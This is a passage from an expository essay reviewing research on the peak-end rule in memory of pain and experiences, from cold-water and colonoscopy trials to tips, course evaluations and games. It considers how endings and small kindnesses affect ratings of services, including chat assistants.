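Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the longer trial. None would have if they had all wanted to minimise their pain, but students who could barely tell the trials apart and picked at random would choose it half the time, so 16 is the fairer comparison. Twenty-two is just far enough above 16 to be statistically significant. In a replication without live ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial, which would not be significant by itself. Across both experiments, 46 of 69 did, and random picking would produce a majority that large less than one time in a hundred.

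The live ratings also helped to explain which trial students chose. Twenty-one students reported a drop of two or more points as the water warmed, and 17 of them chose the longer trial. Of the other eleven, who felt little or no relief, five chose the longer trial and six the shorter. The peak-end rule predicts this pattern. The students who felt relief reported an average of 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90. If the peak was about 8.5 in both trials, their peak-end average was 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. For those who felt no relief, peak and end were much the same in both trials, so neither should have seemed worse. However, the groups were so small that the difference between them would not have been significant if one more of the eleven had chosen the longer trial.

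After choosing, the students said on average that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been easier to cope with. The researchers call these answers simply wrong, because the longer trial contained all the pain of the short one and more. The students were better at judging time. Seventeen correctly said that the longer trial had lasted longer, nine saw no difference and six thought it had been shorter. But their choices correlated at .80 with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable, and at only .16 with which they thought had been longer.

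*Back to Bentham* presents evidence against the idea that the students had a good reason to prefer the longer trial, such as wanting to test themselves or enjoying the warmer water. All of them took their hand out as soon as they could, none described the last stretch as pleasant, and their relief was stronger after the short trial. The result also held for unpleasant noise. People heard ten seconds of a noise at 78 decibels, and the same noise followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. More of them chose to hear the longer one again. Each person made ten choices between sounds, five of them between a long sound and a short one, and the preference did not change over those choices.

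### Patients in pain

Shadmehr (2013), a neuroscientist, suggests that the ending might seem to count for more in the cold-water result simply because people have begun to forget the beginning, and that they might remember the trials differently a few days later. Early results from a study of colonoscopy, a bowel examination with a flexible camera, partly address this concern. Patients judged the procedure straight afterwards and again a month later, and a combination of the worst and final moments predicted both judgments well.

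Redelmeier and Kahneman's complete study, published in 1996, covered 154 colonoscopy patients and 133 patients having lithotripsy, a treatment that breaks up hard deposits such as kidney stones. Patients reported their pain during the procedure and later judged the total pain. Those judgments were strongly related to the peak pain and to the pain in the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as especially bad.

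The colonoscopies varied widely in length, averaging 23 minutes with a standard deviation of 13. Yet duration correlated at only .03 with patients' overall ratings, while the peak-end average correlated at .67. *Back to Bentham* compares the records of two patients. Most people who see the records think Patient B had the worse time, but Patient A, whose procedure stopped while the pain was still high, remembered it as worse than Patient B did.

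The doctors who carried out the procedures judged them similarly, and their ratings of each patient's overall discomfort correlated at .67 with the patient's own. Answers about whether the patient should have had more anaesthetic were almost unrelated to how long the procedure had taken. Reporting pain every minute might have drawn patients' attention to the worst and last moments, so 53 patients gave no live reports and an observer estimated their pain instead. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates still correlated at .71 with what the patients later said.

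This evidence doesn't show that a gentler ending causes patients to remember a procedure more favorably, because patients whose procedures ended gently may have had easier procedures throughout. To test this, the researchers had to change only the endings.

### The randomized trial

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), studied 682 outpatients. Half had the usual procedure. For the other half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what had come before. Staff opened a sealed envelope with the instructions only at the final stage of the examination, so the assignment could not influence how they handled the earlier stages. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

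| | Usual procedure | Longer ending |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Peak pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average of peak and final pain | 5.3 | 4.85 |
| Remembered discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Patients reported the pain in the table during the procedure, and marked the remembered discomfort in the last row on a 10-centimetre line once their sedation had worn off. The average of peak and final pain is calculated from the published group means. It differs between the groups by 0.45, close to the 0.5 difference in remembered discomfort, while average pain differs by only 0.2. The comparison is rough because the patients used two different scales, and the difference in remembered discomfort is uncertain enough to be consistent with either 0.45 or 0.2. The longer-ending group also happened to report slightly less pain early on, which may account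 for a small part of their lower remembered discomfort.

Still, this trial is the strongest evidence of the period that an ending changes memory, because it assigned patients to endings at random. The effect was modest, at half a point or about 0.2 standard deviations. A randomly chosen patient with the longer ending would remember less discomfort than a randomly chosen patient with the usual one about 55 or 56 times in a hundred. The effect was easier to see among the worst memories. When patients ranked the colonoscopy against other unpleasant events, such as a visit to the dentist or two days in bed with flu, 14 per cent of those with the usual ending ranked it as the worst, compared with 8.3 per cent of those with the longer one.

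The same trial also contains evidence against the simplest form of the peak-end rule. Across all the patients, remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (.56) than with peak pain (.44) or final pain (.33). Pain in the first three minutes predicted memory about as well as pain in the last three, at .32. Redelmeier and colleagues do not give a figure for peak and end combined. If peak and final pain were unrelated, the best possible weighting of the two would correlate with memory at .55. If patients with worse peaks also tended to have worse endings, as seems likely, the correlation would be lower. The average therefore predicted these patients' memories at least as well as the peak and end together. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (2022), a later meta-analysis, likewise found that the peak-end combination and the overall average had effects of similar size.

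These findings are compatible. In the correlations, average pain is a good predictor of which patients remembered more pain, because patients who hurt more generally hurt more throughout. The randomized comparison measures the effect of changing only the ending. In the accounting model from the first section, this would mean that a, the weight on the average, is well above zero and e, the weight on the end, is also above zero.

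Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether better memories would bring people back for another examination. They followed the patients through billing records for a median of 5.3 years and found that 53 per cent of those with the longer ending returned, against 48 per cent of those who had the usual procedure, a difference that was not statistically significant. By chance, the usual group included more people who had had a colonoscopy before, were attending for follow-up or turned out to have abnormal findings, all of whom were more likely to return anyway. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers estimated that the longer ending raised the odds of returning by 41 per cent (95 per cent interval, 2 to 96 per cent).

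The adjustment is reasonable, but the researchers had planned the comparison of return rates as their main analysis, and they chose the three factors because those factors predicted return in this same sample. The effect on behaviour is therefore much less certain than the effect on memory. Of the patients who ranked colonoscopy as the worst event on the list, 45 per cent returned, compared with 64 per cent of those who ranked it the least bad. This fits the idea that people choose by what they remember, although people who dread medical procedures might both remember them as worse and avoid them.

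*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* addresses the separate ethical question of whether a doctor may lengthen a procedure to improve the patient's memory of it.

### Known but not used

Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people neglect duration because they don't attend to it, not because they forget it. Students in the film study estimated that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones, which was less than the real ratio but showed that they could tell them apart. Most of the cold-water students who saw a difference in length got it right, but did not use that knowledge. People agree that length matters when someone points it out, but it doesn't come to mind when they ask themselves how bad something was.

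To explain why peaks and endings outweigh duration, Fredrickson and Kahneman borrow the novelist Milan Kundera's idea that memory takes photographs and does not make films. Someone who judges a holiday by a few remembered scenes can average how the scenes felt, but cannot tell from them how long each part lasted. The cold-water paper compares this to vision, which seems to represent objects largely by their edges. People may likewise represent an experience by its turning points and extremes when they evaluate it.

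The researchers thought duration would matter when an episode was much longer or shorter than people expected, and that the first moments might sometimes dominate. Earlier work had shown that how fast things improve or get worse also affects judgments. In most of the researchers' studies, the episodes were short and participants had little to do except endure or watch them. None of the episodes described in *Back to Bentham* mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. A conversation with an assistant often does, and the user takes an active part.

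Carmon and Kahneman's study of waiting came closer to examining a mixed experience. People who joined an unusually short simulated queue felt good, apparently because they hoped to be done quickly, and kept feeling good for quite a while even when the queue moved slowly. When they gave up hope of a short wait, their feelings turned sharply negative. Their overall ratings reflected only this final disappointment. Fredrickson and Kahneman infer that an ending's influence depends on what the outcome means to the person. For the traveller with the train ticket, the ending that counts may be that she still cannot take the later train, however kind the goodbye.

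## Where the peak-end rule holds and where it fails, 1998 to 2026

Many later studies, like the early ones, tested the peak-end rule by comparing the peak-end average with the rating people gave afterwards. The two usually correlate well. But people who hurt a lot at the worst and last moments tend to hurt a lot throughout, so the correlation can be high even if nobody gives endings extra weight.

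### Endings and averages move together

Suppose five patients each report their pain four times on a scale from 0 to 10, and each later gives an overall rating equal to the average of the four reports.

| Patient | Reports | Average (also the rating) | Peak | End | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 5, 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 3, 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
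| 4 | 6, 7, 4, 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5, 8, 6, 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |

The last report made up a quarter of each of these ratings, the same as every other report. Even so, the peak-end average correlates with the ratings at .89, and the last report alone at .61. Someone who saw only those correlations might think that the ending had shaped the patients' memories.

Real ratings are noisier, but the problem remains. If ratings depend only on the average plus unrelated noise, then

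r(peak-end, rating) = r(peak-end, average) × r(average, rating)

With invented but plausible values of .90 and .65 on the right, the peak-end average would correlate with ratings at about .59. *From Experience to Memory* cites an earlier meta-analysis which found that the peak, end and average of an experience often correlate highly, and more so when the experience varies more.

Studies that randomly assign people to different endings are stronger, but finding that a milder ending improves ratings does not by itself show that endings get extra weight. If patient 4's last report dropped from 3 to 1, someone who averaged everything would lower the rating by half a point, and someone who followed the peak-end rule would lower it by a full point. The randomized colonoscopy trial had a mild form of this problem, since its longer ending also slightly reduced average pain.

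A better test changes only the position of a moment. Taking two points off patient 4's third report would again lower the average by half a point, but it would not change the peak-end average. Reversing the order also works. The reports 3, 4, 7, 6 have the same average and peak as 6, 7, 4, 3, so only someone who cares about order would rate them differently.

In 2016 Tully and Meyvis questioned the end effect, arguing that endings are not inherently overweighted in retrospective ratings. In their view, a study has to show that the ending predicts ratings beyond what the average of the whole experience already predicts. Many of the studies supporting the end effect did not include that average.

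*All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, is the largest summary of the evidence. The peak-end average correlated with retrospective ratings at .581 (95 per cent interval, .487 to .661), so it accounts for about a third of the variation in them. It predicted ratings better than the experience's first moment, least intense moment, trend or variability did. Duration had essentially no effect.

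This is good evidence that two moments can stand in for a whole experience when predicting a rating. It also agrees with the earlier evidence that people do not add up their feelings over time. But the overall average predicted ratings about as well as the peak-end average did. Because the two averages are so closely related, the pooled correlation cannot show that people overweight endings or separate the ending's contribution from the peak's. The peak also has an advantage over any fixed moment because researchers find it by looking through the whole series, so it carries some information about all the other moments.

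### Trend and duration

Some of the clearest evidence that order matters comes from experiments with mirrored patterns. Ariely was a long-time burn patient who doubted the usual advice about removing dressings. *Combining Experiences Over Time* (Ariely, 1998) reports that 16 of the 18 medical staff he surveyed at a burn centre believed that a shorter, more intense procedure leaves a less painful memory.

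In Ariely's first experiment, 20 volunteers felt brief heat on the forearm at temperatures between 45 and 48 °C. The changing patterns came in four mirrored pairs with the same total heat, one ending hot and the other cooler. Volunteers rated the overall pain after each pattern. Relative to the spread of each person's ratings, patterns that ended hot scored about one standard deviation higher than their mirror images.

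Averaging cannot easily explain that gap, but every hot ending was also a rising one, so the experiment could not separate the final intensity from the trend. In a second experiment, a vise pressed on one finger of each of 40 people, set to that person's own pain threshold. Ariely fitted a model that included the peak, the final intensity, the average, the duration and the speed of change in each half. How fast the pain rose or fell in the second half predicted ratings best. The peak and final intensity also mattered, but less.

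The meta-analysis found that trend was a weaker predictor than peak and end. The disagreement with Ariely may come from his stimuli, which he designed to rise and fall steeply, unlike many everyday experiences. For a conversation, his result suggests that a warm goodbye might count for less after several helpful replies than after a clear improvement.

Duration also mattered more than the early studies implied. Extending constant heat from 10 to 14 seconds changed ratings only at the lowest temperature, which some volunteers had barely felt as pain after 10 seconds. When the heat varied, longer patterns hurt more. In the vise experiment, extending the pressure from 10 to 40 seconds raised the rescaled ratings by 5.5 points when the pressure varied and 2.4 points when it was constant. Ariely suggests that people adapt to steady pain, and that this adaptation cancels out the effect of the extra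 time.

*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) as finding that duration also counts when something draws attention to it, or when people see the episode as one extended event with clear limits. A user who watches the clock while an assistant fails three times may well take the lost time into account.

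### Breaking an experience into parts

People often experience things in parts, such as the acts of a play or the days of a trip. In *On the Making of an Experience*, Ariely and Zauberman (2000) proposed that once a part is over, people keep an overall verdict on it but forget how it changed from moment to moment, and that they later judge the whole mostly by averaging these verdicts.

Their example is a play that a viewer would rate 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 at successive points. If she judges any continuous stretch by averaging its mean rating and its final rating, she gives the whole play 7.75 and the same play in reverse order 5.25. If intervals divide the play into three equal acts, and she judges each act this way and averages the results, the improving play gets 6.75 and the worsening one 6.25. The gap falls from 2.5 points to 0.5. If she judged all six points separately, the gap would disappear.

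Ariely and Zauberman tested the idea on 54 students, who listened to series of annoying sounds and rated each series from 0 to 100. Some series played without a pause, and five-second silences split the others into parts.

| | Louder towards the end | Quieter towards the end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 81.5 | 51.3 | 30.1 |
| Split by silences | 74.3 | 58.8 | 15.5 |

Every series had the same total amount of sound, so the gap comes from order alone. The silences halved the gap. In a second experiment, 120 students watched simulated share portfolios rise or fall and then rated their satisfaction with their own performance. The gap also narrowed when the display moved in five steps instead of smoothly.

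Asking people to rate their feelings as they went along also weakened the effect of order, shrinking the gap between the two kinds of sound series from about 28 points to about 19. Ariely had found the same with the vise, where people who gave live ratings seemed to base their final rating partly on the average of those ratings. Many tests of the peak-end rule use live ratings, so they may understate how much endings count for people who aren't asked to rate an experience as it happens. By the same logic, an assistant that asks for a turn rating (a score for a single reply) after every message might reduce the effect of its goodbye on the conversation rating.

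### Meals, holidays and whole days

The rule has done less well in studies outside the laboratory, several of which Li and colleagues review. Rode and colleagues found that people neglected the length of meals, as expected, but that peaks and endings had minimal effects on how they remembered the meals. Kemp and colleagues followed people on holidays of two to sixteen days. Average daily happiness best predicted how happy people recalled being, both straight afterwards and a month later.

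Miron-Shatz asked people in three national samples to reconstruct a day episode by episode and then judge it. Their average feeling, weighted by how long each episode lasted, best predicted their judgment. People largely ignored how the day ended, and peaks mattered mainly when they compared one day with another. A day is an odd test of endings, though, because its last episode may be brushing one's teeth, which few people would see as the day's point or conclusion.

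*From Experience to Memory* tested the rule on a more complicated experience, a film with a proper ending. Forty students watched a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes in which the viewer is an android that two scientists have just brought to life. The scientists are thrilled, but then one reveals that he wants to erase the android's mind to make room for his dead mother's, attacks his colleague and pulls out the plug.

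The students retold the story, rated how they had felt overall, and then rated each part of their own retelling. Right after the film, the rating of the most pleasant part predicted the overall rating best, accounting for 41.9 per cent of its variation, compared with 29.3 per cent for the average of all the parts. About a week later, the average was the best predictor, accounting for 46.2 per cent. The ending alone was not a significant predictor at either time.

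The film also shows how hard it is to apply the rule to a mixture of good and bad. On a nine-point scale with 5 as neutral, the best part averaged 7.3 and the worst 2.4, so the worst was slightly further from neutral. Taking the worst part as the peak gives a peak-end value of 3.1, while taking the best part gives 5.5. The students' actual ratings averaged 5.9, so they remembered the film more favorably than its most intense moment and violent ending would suggest.

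Forty students are too few to rank the predictors with confidence. An R² of 29.3 per cent corresponds to a correlation of .54, and with a sample that small the true correlation could lie between about .28 and .73. The students also rated the parts from memory, after giving their overall rating, so the ratings of the parts may partly reflect the overall rating they were supposed to explain.

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, combined four samples in which 1,889 people reported their wellbeing as they went about daily life, 131,575 times in total or about 70 times each. When people later judged the whole period, peaks and ends had a disproportionate influence. The strength of that influence depended on whether the question was general or more specific, and on whether the researchers defined a peak or an end as a single report,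 a day or a week. Some of the disagreement between earlier studies may therefore come from how they worded the question and defined an ending.

### Good and bad feelings

Most of these studies placed feelings on one scale from bad to good, which could hide a difference in how people judge bad and good experiences. People tend to remember bad events better than good ones, so a very bad moment should stand out in memory while good moments blur together. People who can't recall the good moments clearly may rely on how they felt most recently.

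Two studies of weekly mood tested the peak-end rule by asking about good and bad feelings separately. In the larger study, 1,812 American adults reported their feelings by telephone on seven evenings, and on the last evening they also judged the past week. The researchers put the average, the best or worst day, and the last day into a single model, so each weight shows what that predictor adds beyond the other two.

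| | Good feelings | Bad feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the days | .71 | .63 |
| Most intense day | .00 | .21 |
| Last day | .22 | −.01 |

The average had the most influence in both columns. The last day also influenced the memory of good feelings, and the worst day influenced the memory of bad ones. The smaller study, with 162 people over five days, had results in the same direction but was too small to establish the difference.

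The result for good feelings is somewhat uncertain, because people reported on the last day and the whole week in the same phone call, and their mood during the call could have raised or lowered both answers. Still, if the pattern holds for shorter experiences, a kind goodbye might make the traveller remember the chat as more pleasant without making her remember the misreading as less annoying. A single satisfaction score that combines the two would then go up.

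### Delay

Most ratings come within seconds of the conversation, when its ending is most likely to influence them. Geng and colleagues asked people about their holidays one day, three weeks and seven weeks after they returned. Peaks and ends predicted the first two judgments but not the third. Li and colleagues explain that after a long delay, people rely more on what they know about an event in general and less on its details.

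The film study suggests a faster decline, since within about a week the best part stopped predicting ratings better than the average did. But peak and final pain still predicted colonoscopy patients' judgments after a month. The time it takes for endings to stop mattering probably varies, and people may remember the details of a vivid or painful experience for longer than those of a short film. If holidays are any guide, when a company sends a follow-up question after two weeks, the answers could still reflect how the interaction ended.

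### Two studies from 2026

Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, studied people using a vocabulary app, an experience closer to a chat than exposure to cold water or heat. In their first experiment, 32 students learned either four or eight words, then saw a completion page and a final check-in page. The eight-word task took nearly twice as long (115 seconds against 61), but the two groups gave similar overall ratings.

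Overall ratings correlated at .761 with the peak-end average of the page ratings and at only .314 with the average of all pages. But Xie and Li collected the page ratings after the task, by replaying a screen recording and asking the students to rate each page. They then asked for the overall rating, so the students had just reviewed every page, finishing with the last one.

The second experiment is more informative because Xie and Li changed the pages. They randomly assigned 56 students to four groups of 14 and showed some of them a brighter completion page, check-in page or both, with warmer colours and cartoon-like figures. Students rated the whole task from −4 to +4.

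| | Plain check-in page | Brighter check-in page |
|---|---|---|
| Plain completion page | 1.60 | 2.69 |
| Brighter completion page | 2.60 | 2.87 |

Each change alone raised the rating by about a point, but both together raised it by only 1.27. This is consistent with a limit on how much a pretty page can raise the rating, and also with the two pages coming one after the other. Xie and Li treat the completion page as the likely peak because six of 16 students in the first experiment had rated it highest, but it also came near the end.

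Their figures imply that the eight-word task had about nineteen pages. The brighter check-in page scored 1.14 points higher than the plain one, so if students had weighted all the pages equally, it would have raised the overall rating by about 0.06. The actual increase, averaged over both versions of the completion page, was 0.68, far too large for plain averaging to explain. The increase could still reflect a lift in mood just before the rating, and the replay showed the brighter page a second time. No group saw the decoration on an early page, so the experiment did not test whether its position mattered.

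Li and colleagues surveyed 324 outpatients at a hospital of traditional Chinese medicine in Xinjiang, who began answering a median of 4.1 minutes after leaving the consulting room. Patients' ratings of the end of the visit correlated with their trust in the doctor at .861. Their ratings of the process as a whole, which covered things like clear procedures and an attentive doctor, correlated with trust at .839. The correlations with overall satisfaction were .711 for the end and .708 for the process. Differences this small could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

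The ratings of the process and of the ending also correlated with each other at .867. This may be a halo effect, in which patients who liked the doctor rated everything highly and unhappy patients rated everything low. Each patient gave all their answers in one questionnaire, on similar scales. Patients who had scanned a code on their take-home instructions, or planned to, rated every measure more than a point lower on a five-point scale than patients who did not. Such a gap in ratings of both the waiting-area information and trust is hard to explain unless a general impression shaped most of the answers.

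Li and colleagues acknowledge the halo problem and say that their design cannot show what caused what. They also don't claim to have found each patient's most intense moment, since they asked about moments they had picked in advance. Their survey shows that a strong correlation between the ending and satisfaction is easy to obtain in a service setting, and that it means little without a comparison with the rest of the visit.

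### When an ending should matter most

An ending should weigh most when people judge the experience as a single whole, soon afterward, without having rated its parts. It should also weigh more when feelings have been strong, when the last stretch is clearly better or worse than what came before, and when people see that stretch as the conclusion. Li and colleagues add that pleasant everyday episodes often end gradually, while unpleasant ones tend to stop at a definite point.

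The traveller's chat meets several of these conditions. She rates it within seconds, she answers a single question about the whole chat, and she knows from the rating box that it is over. The warm goodbye is also better than anything before it, so she leaves with the impression that the chat improved.

Other features of the chat suggest that the goodbye may matter less. A question about a train ticket rarely stirs strong feelings, and when feelings are mild, the peak and end may add little to what researchers can predict from the average. She has had both good and bad moments, and the misreading is the sort of bad moment people tend to remember. The pauses while she reads and types may also break up the chat, like the silences between the sounds, although each reply depends on the one before, which should help her see the chat as a single experience. If she had also asked about luggage and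 a seat, she might judge the three answers separately, and the goodbye would mostly affect her judgment of the last.

The weekly mood data give a rough idea of how much extra weight an ending gets. For good feelings, the last day received about a fifth of the total weight and the week's average received nearly all the rest. With those weights, the warm goodbye in the traveller's example raises her remembered value by 0.33 instead of 0.32, before any effect of mood. The close match is a coincidence, because the original weights were invented, and a week of feelings is very different from a ten-minute chat. Still, the data suggest that an extra weight of about a fifth to a quarter is not unreasonably large. Chatbot researchers have looked for the same recency effect in ratings of whole dialogues.

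An ending has more influence on the rating of a shorter experience, even when the person weights every moment equally. After nine moments rated +1, a goodbye rated +2 raises the average from 1 to 1.1, but after only three such moments it raises the average to 1.25. A cheerful last line can therefore noticeably change the score of a very short chat without any bias in memory.

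## Pleasant closings and small gifts in restaurants, classrooms, games and clinics

In most of the experiments so far, nobody's income depended on the ratings, but in restaurants and universities it can. Tips are often all that American waiters take home. Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018) note in *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching* that universities use student evaluations when they hire staff, distribute funds and change curricula. Researchers have tested small kindnesses in both places. Others have rearranged games and computer tasks so that the ending is easier, and doctors have disagreed about whether they may do something similar with patients.

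### Gifts just before the judgment

The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022) describes a 2007 study by Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee that, like the 1978 gift experiment, used a gift unrelated to what people were rating. Students in two statistics courses and one research methods course filled in a nine-question evaluation of their lectures, scoring each question from 1 to 5. In half of the sections, the experimenter first passed round a bag of small chocolate bars. He said they were left over from another event and that he "just wanted to get rid of" them, so that nobody would think they were a present from the teacher.

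Students who were offered chocolate gave an average rating of 4.07, and the others gave 3.85. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 98 students, according to The Harvard Crimson (2007), a student newspaper. The published p-value is .05, but the test statistic gives about .053, just above the usual .05 threshold. The size of the effect is also unclear, since Youmans and Jee report 0.33 standard deviations but their published means and standard deviations imply 0.25. Either figure is more than twice the 0.1 standard deviations in the invented example of the traveller's mood lift.

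*Does Distributing Chocolate in Class Boost Instructor Course Ratings?* (2018), a conference abstract, notes that nobody had yet replicated the effect and announces a test with a larger and more varied sample, but gives no results.

Hessler and colleagues tried something similar at a German medical school. According to the education magazine Tes, the idea came from a colleague who gave the same talk in summer and winter, brought chocolate only in December, and got better evaluations in winter. The researchers randomly assigned 118 students in 20 groups to an emergency medicine session with or without 500 grams of chocolate cookies per group. The groups with cookies rated their teachers about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher and the course about half a standard deviation higher. They also rated the course material higher, although it was the same for everyone.

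These effects are large, but they are less certain than a sample of 118 students would suggest. Members of each group shared the cookies, the room and the conversation, so the trial is closer to a comparison of 20 groups than of 118 separate people. The cookies were also within reach during the session and presumably made it more pleasant, so part of the higher score may be fair. Chocolate handed out with the evaluation form would not justify higher scores in this way.

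In restaurants, customers tip the person who gives them the sweet. *Sweetening the Till* (Strohmetz, Rind and colleagues, 2002) reports two experiments on sweets that came with the bill. In the first, a piece of chocolate raised the average tip from 15 to 18 per cent of the bill. Now I Know's *How to Mint Extra Tips?* describes the second, in which one experienced waitress served 80 dining parties and presented each bill in a way chosen at random. One piece per person raised tips by 3 per cent compared with no sweets, and two pieces raised them by 14 per cent. When she offered one piece, turned to leave, then came back and offered another, tips were 21 per cent higher than with no sweets, at about 23 per cent of the bill instead of 19.

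Only about twenty parties received the bill each way, and the waitress knew which way she was using, so the exact figures are not very reliable. *Tipping Tips*, a master's thesis by Rodrigue (1999), has far more data but a weaker design. Eighteen servers left two mints per customer in the second and fourth weeks of a month and none in the first and third. Across more than 9,000 orders, the average tips in the four weeks were 14.2, 16.2, 14.1 and 16.0 per cent. The servers may have been friendlier in the weeks with mints, but a change of season or clientele is unlikely to explain why tips rose and fell with the mints.

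Strohmetz and colleagues argue that reciprocity, the urge to return a favour, explains their customers' tips better than a good mood does. The waitress earned more when she came back with a second sweet than when she offered two at once, although she gave away no more chocolate. That fits reciprocity, but the charming gesture could also have improved customers' mood more than the chocolate alone. Reciprocity is a poor explanation for the classroom study, because the leftovers came from a stranger and the students had no favour to return to the lecturer.

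The accounting model in the first section probably needs an added term for returning a favour. Giving five stars takes little effort, so it is an easy way to repay someone who has been kind. If people do the same for a chat assistant, its compliments could raise the score without improving the user's mood or memory of the conversation.

### Closings that belong to the service

Servers can also end a meal well without giving a gift. *Tip Levels and Service* (Lynn, 2003) collects experiments on what servers write or say when they bring the bill.

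| Closing | Usual tip (% of bill) | Tip with the closing (% of bill) |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank you" written on the bill | 16 | 18 |
| Smiling face drawn by a waitress | 28 | 33 |
| Smiling face drawn by a waiter | 21 | 18 |
| Written forecast of good weather | 19 | 22 |
| Thanking the customer by name | 14 | 15 |

Several of these results come from one or two servers in one restaurant. The drawing that raised a waitress's tips did not raise a waiter's, which if anything fell. Researchers suspected that customers found it out of place from a man.

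A good weather forecast written on a restaurant bill is similar to the cheerful last line of a chat. A waitress in New Jersey wrote on some bills that the next day's weather was supposed to be good and that she hoped the customers would enjoy it. In an earlier experiment that Rodrigue describes, a server misreported the current weather to customers who could not see outside, and those who believed it was sunny tipped more, so the remark did not have to be true. Lynn advises managers not to encourage lying, though they may remind servers to mention a good forecast when there is one.

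Rodrigue's test of thanking customers by name was large, with 20 servers and nearly 7,800 credit card payments, but some servers evidently chose whom to thank by name. Each server was supposed to flip a coin and then say either "Thank you Mr./Ms. X. I hope you enjoyed your meal" or the same words without the name. They used the name with 2,489 dinner customers and left it out with 2,122, while at lunch they used it with 1,431 and left it out with 1,745. A fair coin would produce an imbalance as large as either of these less than once in a million tries. If the servers picked customers who seemed friendly, the name may explain little of the extra 1.5 points.

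Lynn's evidence suggests that tips reflect the quality of service very little. Across 14 studies of 2,645 dining parties, the average correlation between tips and customers' ratings of the service was only .11, which accounts for about one per cent of the variation in tips. In a later survey of 1,393 parties in Houston, the correlation was .07, and a one-point improvement in service on a five-point scale went with a tip about 1.5 percentage points higher. Rodrigue's mints raised tips by about two percentage points. Lynn notes that thanking customers in writing or by name raises tips about as much as improving the service from average to excellent.

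Lynn argues that small gains in tips justify writing two words on a bill, which is easy and sure to succeed, but not the effort of giving better service, which is hard and may fail. He concludes that managers should teach such gestures, because they improve servers' pay and morale, but should stop using tips to measure customer satisfaction. He thought a practitioner who told him that higher tips would mean happier customers was mistaken.

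Tips reflect gratitude, habit and social pressure, so they are a worse measure of satisfaction than ratings. Games and computer tasks allow a cleaner test because a designer can move the hard part without changing the total work. In 2015 Andy Cockburn and colleagues asked people to complete two sequences of five screens and say which they preferred. Both sequences had 25 sliders to set to target values, and they differed only in how many sliders were on each screen. For example, using invented numbers, screens with 5, 6, 6, 5 and 3 sliders have the same total as screens with 3, 4, 5, 5 and 8, but the first sequence has a lower peak of effort and an easier end.

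Changing only the peak or only the end made no significant difference to people's preferences, but changing both did. The test kept the total and the average the same, as the previous section called for. The result supports the peak-end rule when the peak and end change together, but gives little support to the idea that an easier ending is enough by itself. A sequence that eases off also has a favourable trend, which Ariely found to matter more than either the peak or the end.

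In 2016 Carl Gutwin, Cockburn and others did the same with games, including a pattern-matching game modelled on Bejeweled and a quick-reaction game. They rearranged the difficulty so that the peak and ending were favourable, unfavourable or neutral. This strongly affected how challenging players remembered the games to be, but had mixed effects on how much fun they reported and whether they wanted to play again. Some results supported the peak-end rule, others showed no significant difference, and none went significantly against it.

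In the games, the ending seems to affect some judgments more than others. A player who finishes on an easy level may remember the game as easier without having liked it any better. The traveller's warm goodbye might likewise make the exchange seem smoother in hindsight, but whether that affects her score would depend on what she is asked to rate.

### When an extra lowers the rating

A pleasant addition can also lower satisfaction. In 2008 Amy Do, Alexander Rupert and George Wolford tested how people respond to something very good followed by something merely nice. One experiment used DVDs. In the other, children trick-or-treating at Halloween got either a full-size chocolate bar or the same bar followed by a piece of gum. The children who also got gum reported being less happy with their treats than those who got only the chocolate.

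The Halloween result is the cold-water result in reverse, and it also violates temporal monotonicity. Both results follow if people judge by some kind of average. But the Halloween result is consistent with both plain averaging and the peak-end rule, because the gum lowers the average of the treats as well as the ending. Perhaps the gum also made the children think the giver was less generous.

The accounting model gives the condition under which a closing helps. Suppose a conversation has had n moments, and the goodbye feels like g. As long as the goodbye is not the new peak,

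change in remembered value = a × (g − average) / (n + 1) + e × (g − previous end)

A goodbye improves the memory if it is better than both the average moment and the one just before it, and damages the memory if it is worse than both. With the weights from the first section, the dull goodbye described there (+1) lowers the remembered value by 0.60 when it follows nine moments at +3, as in that example, and raises it by 0.90 when it follows nine moments at −2.

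If this simple model is roughly right, a friendly sign-off raises the score most when the conversation has gone badly, and may slightly lower it when the conversation has gone very well. The second chocolate raised restaurant tips, but this doesn't contradict the model, because the second chocolate was as good as the first and customers may have been repaying the gift. Nobody in these experiments rated a conversation, and a better mood or a wish to be polite could outweigh the loss. Still, adding warmth seems least likely to help when a routine paragraph of good wishes follows an excellent answer.

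### High scores beside written complaints

In a recent baseball study, some fans complained and still gave high marks. *The signal is the ceiling* uses 9,961 surveys that fans of five Major League teams completed after games between March and June 2025. Fans scored their overall experience from 0 to 10 and explained the score in their own words, and about half gave a 9 or 10. The researchers then had language models predict the scores from the comments alone.

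The best setup, which used GPT-4.1, came within one point of the fan's rating 69 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of its larger misses were too low. One fan who described an exciting win and a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor gave an 8, but the model predicted 4. Larger misses were more common when fans mentioned queues (39 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in other comments), and comments about parking, exits and traffic followed much the same pattern.

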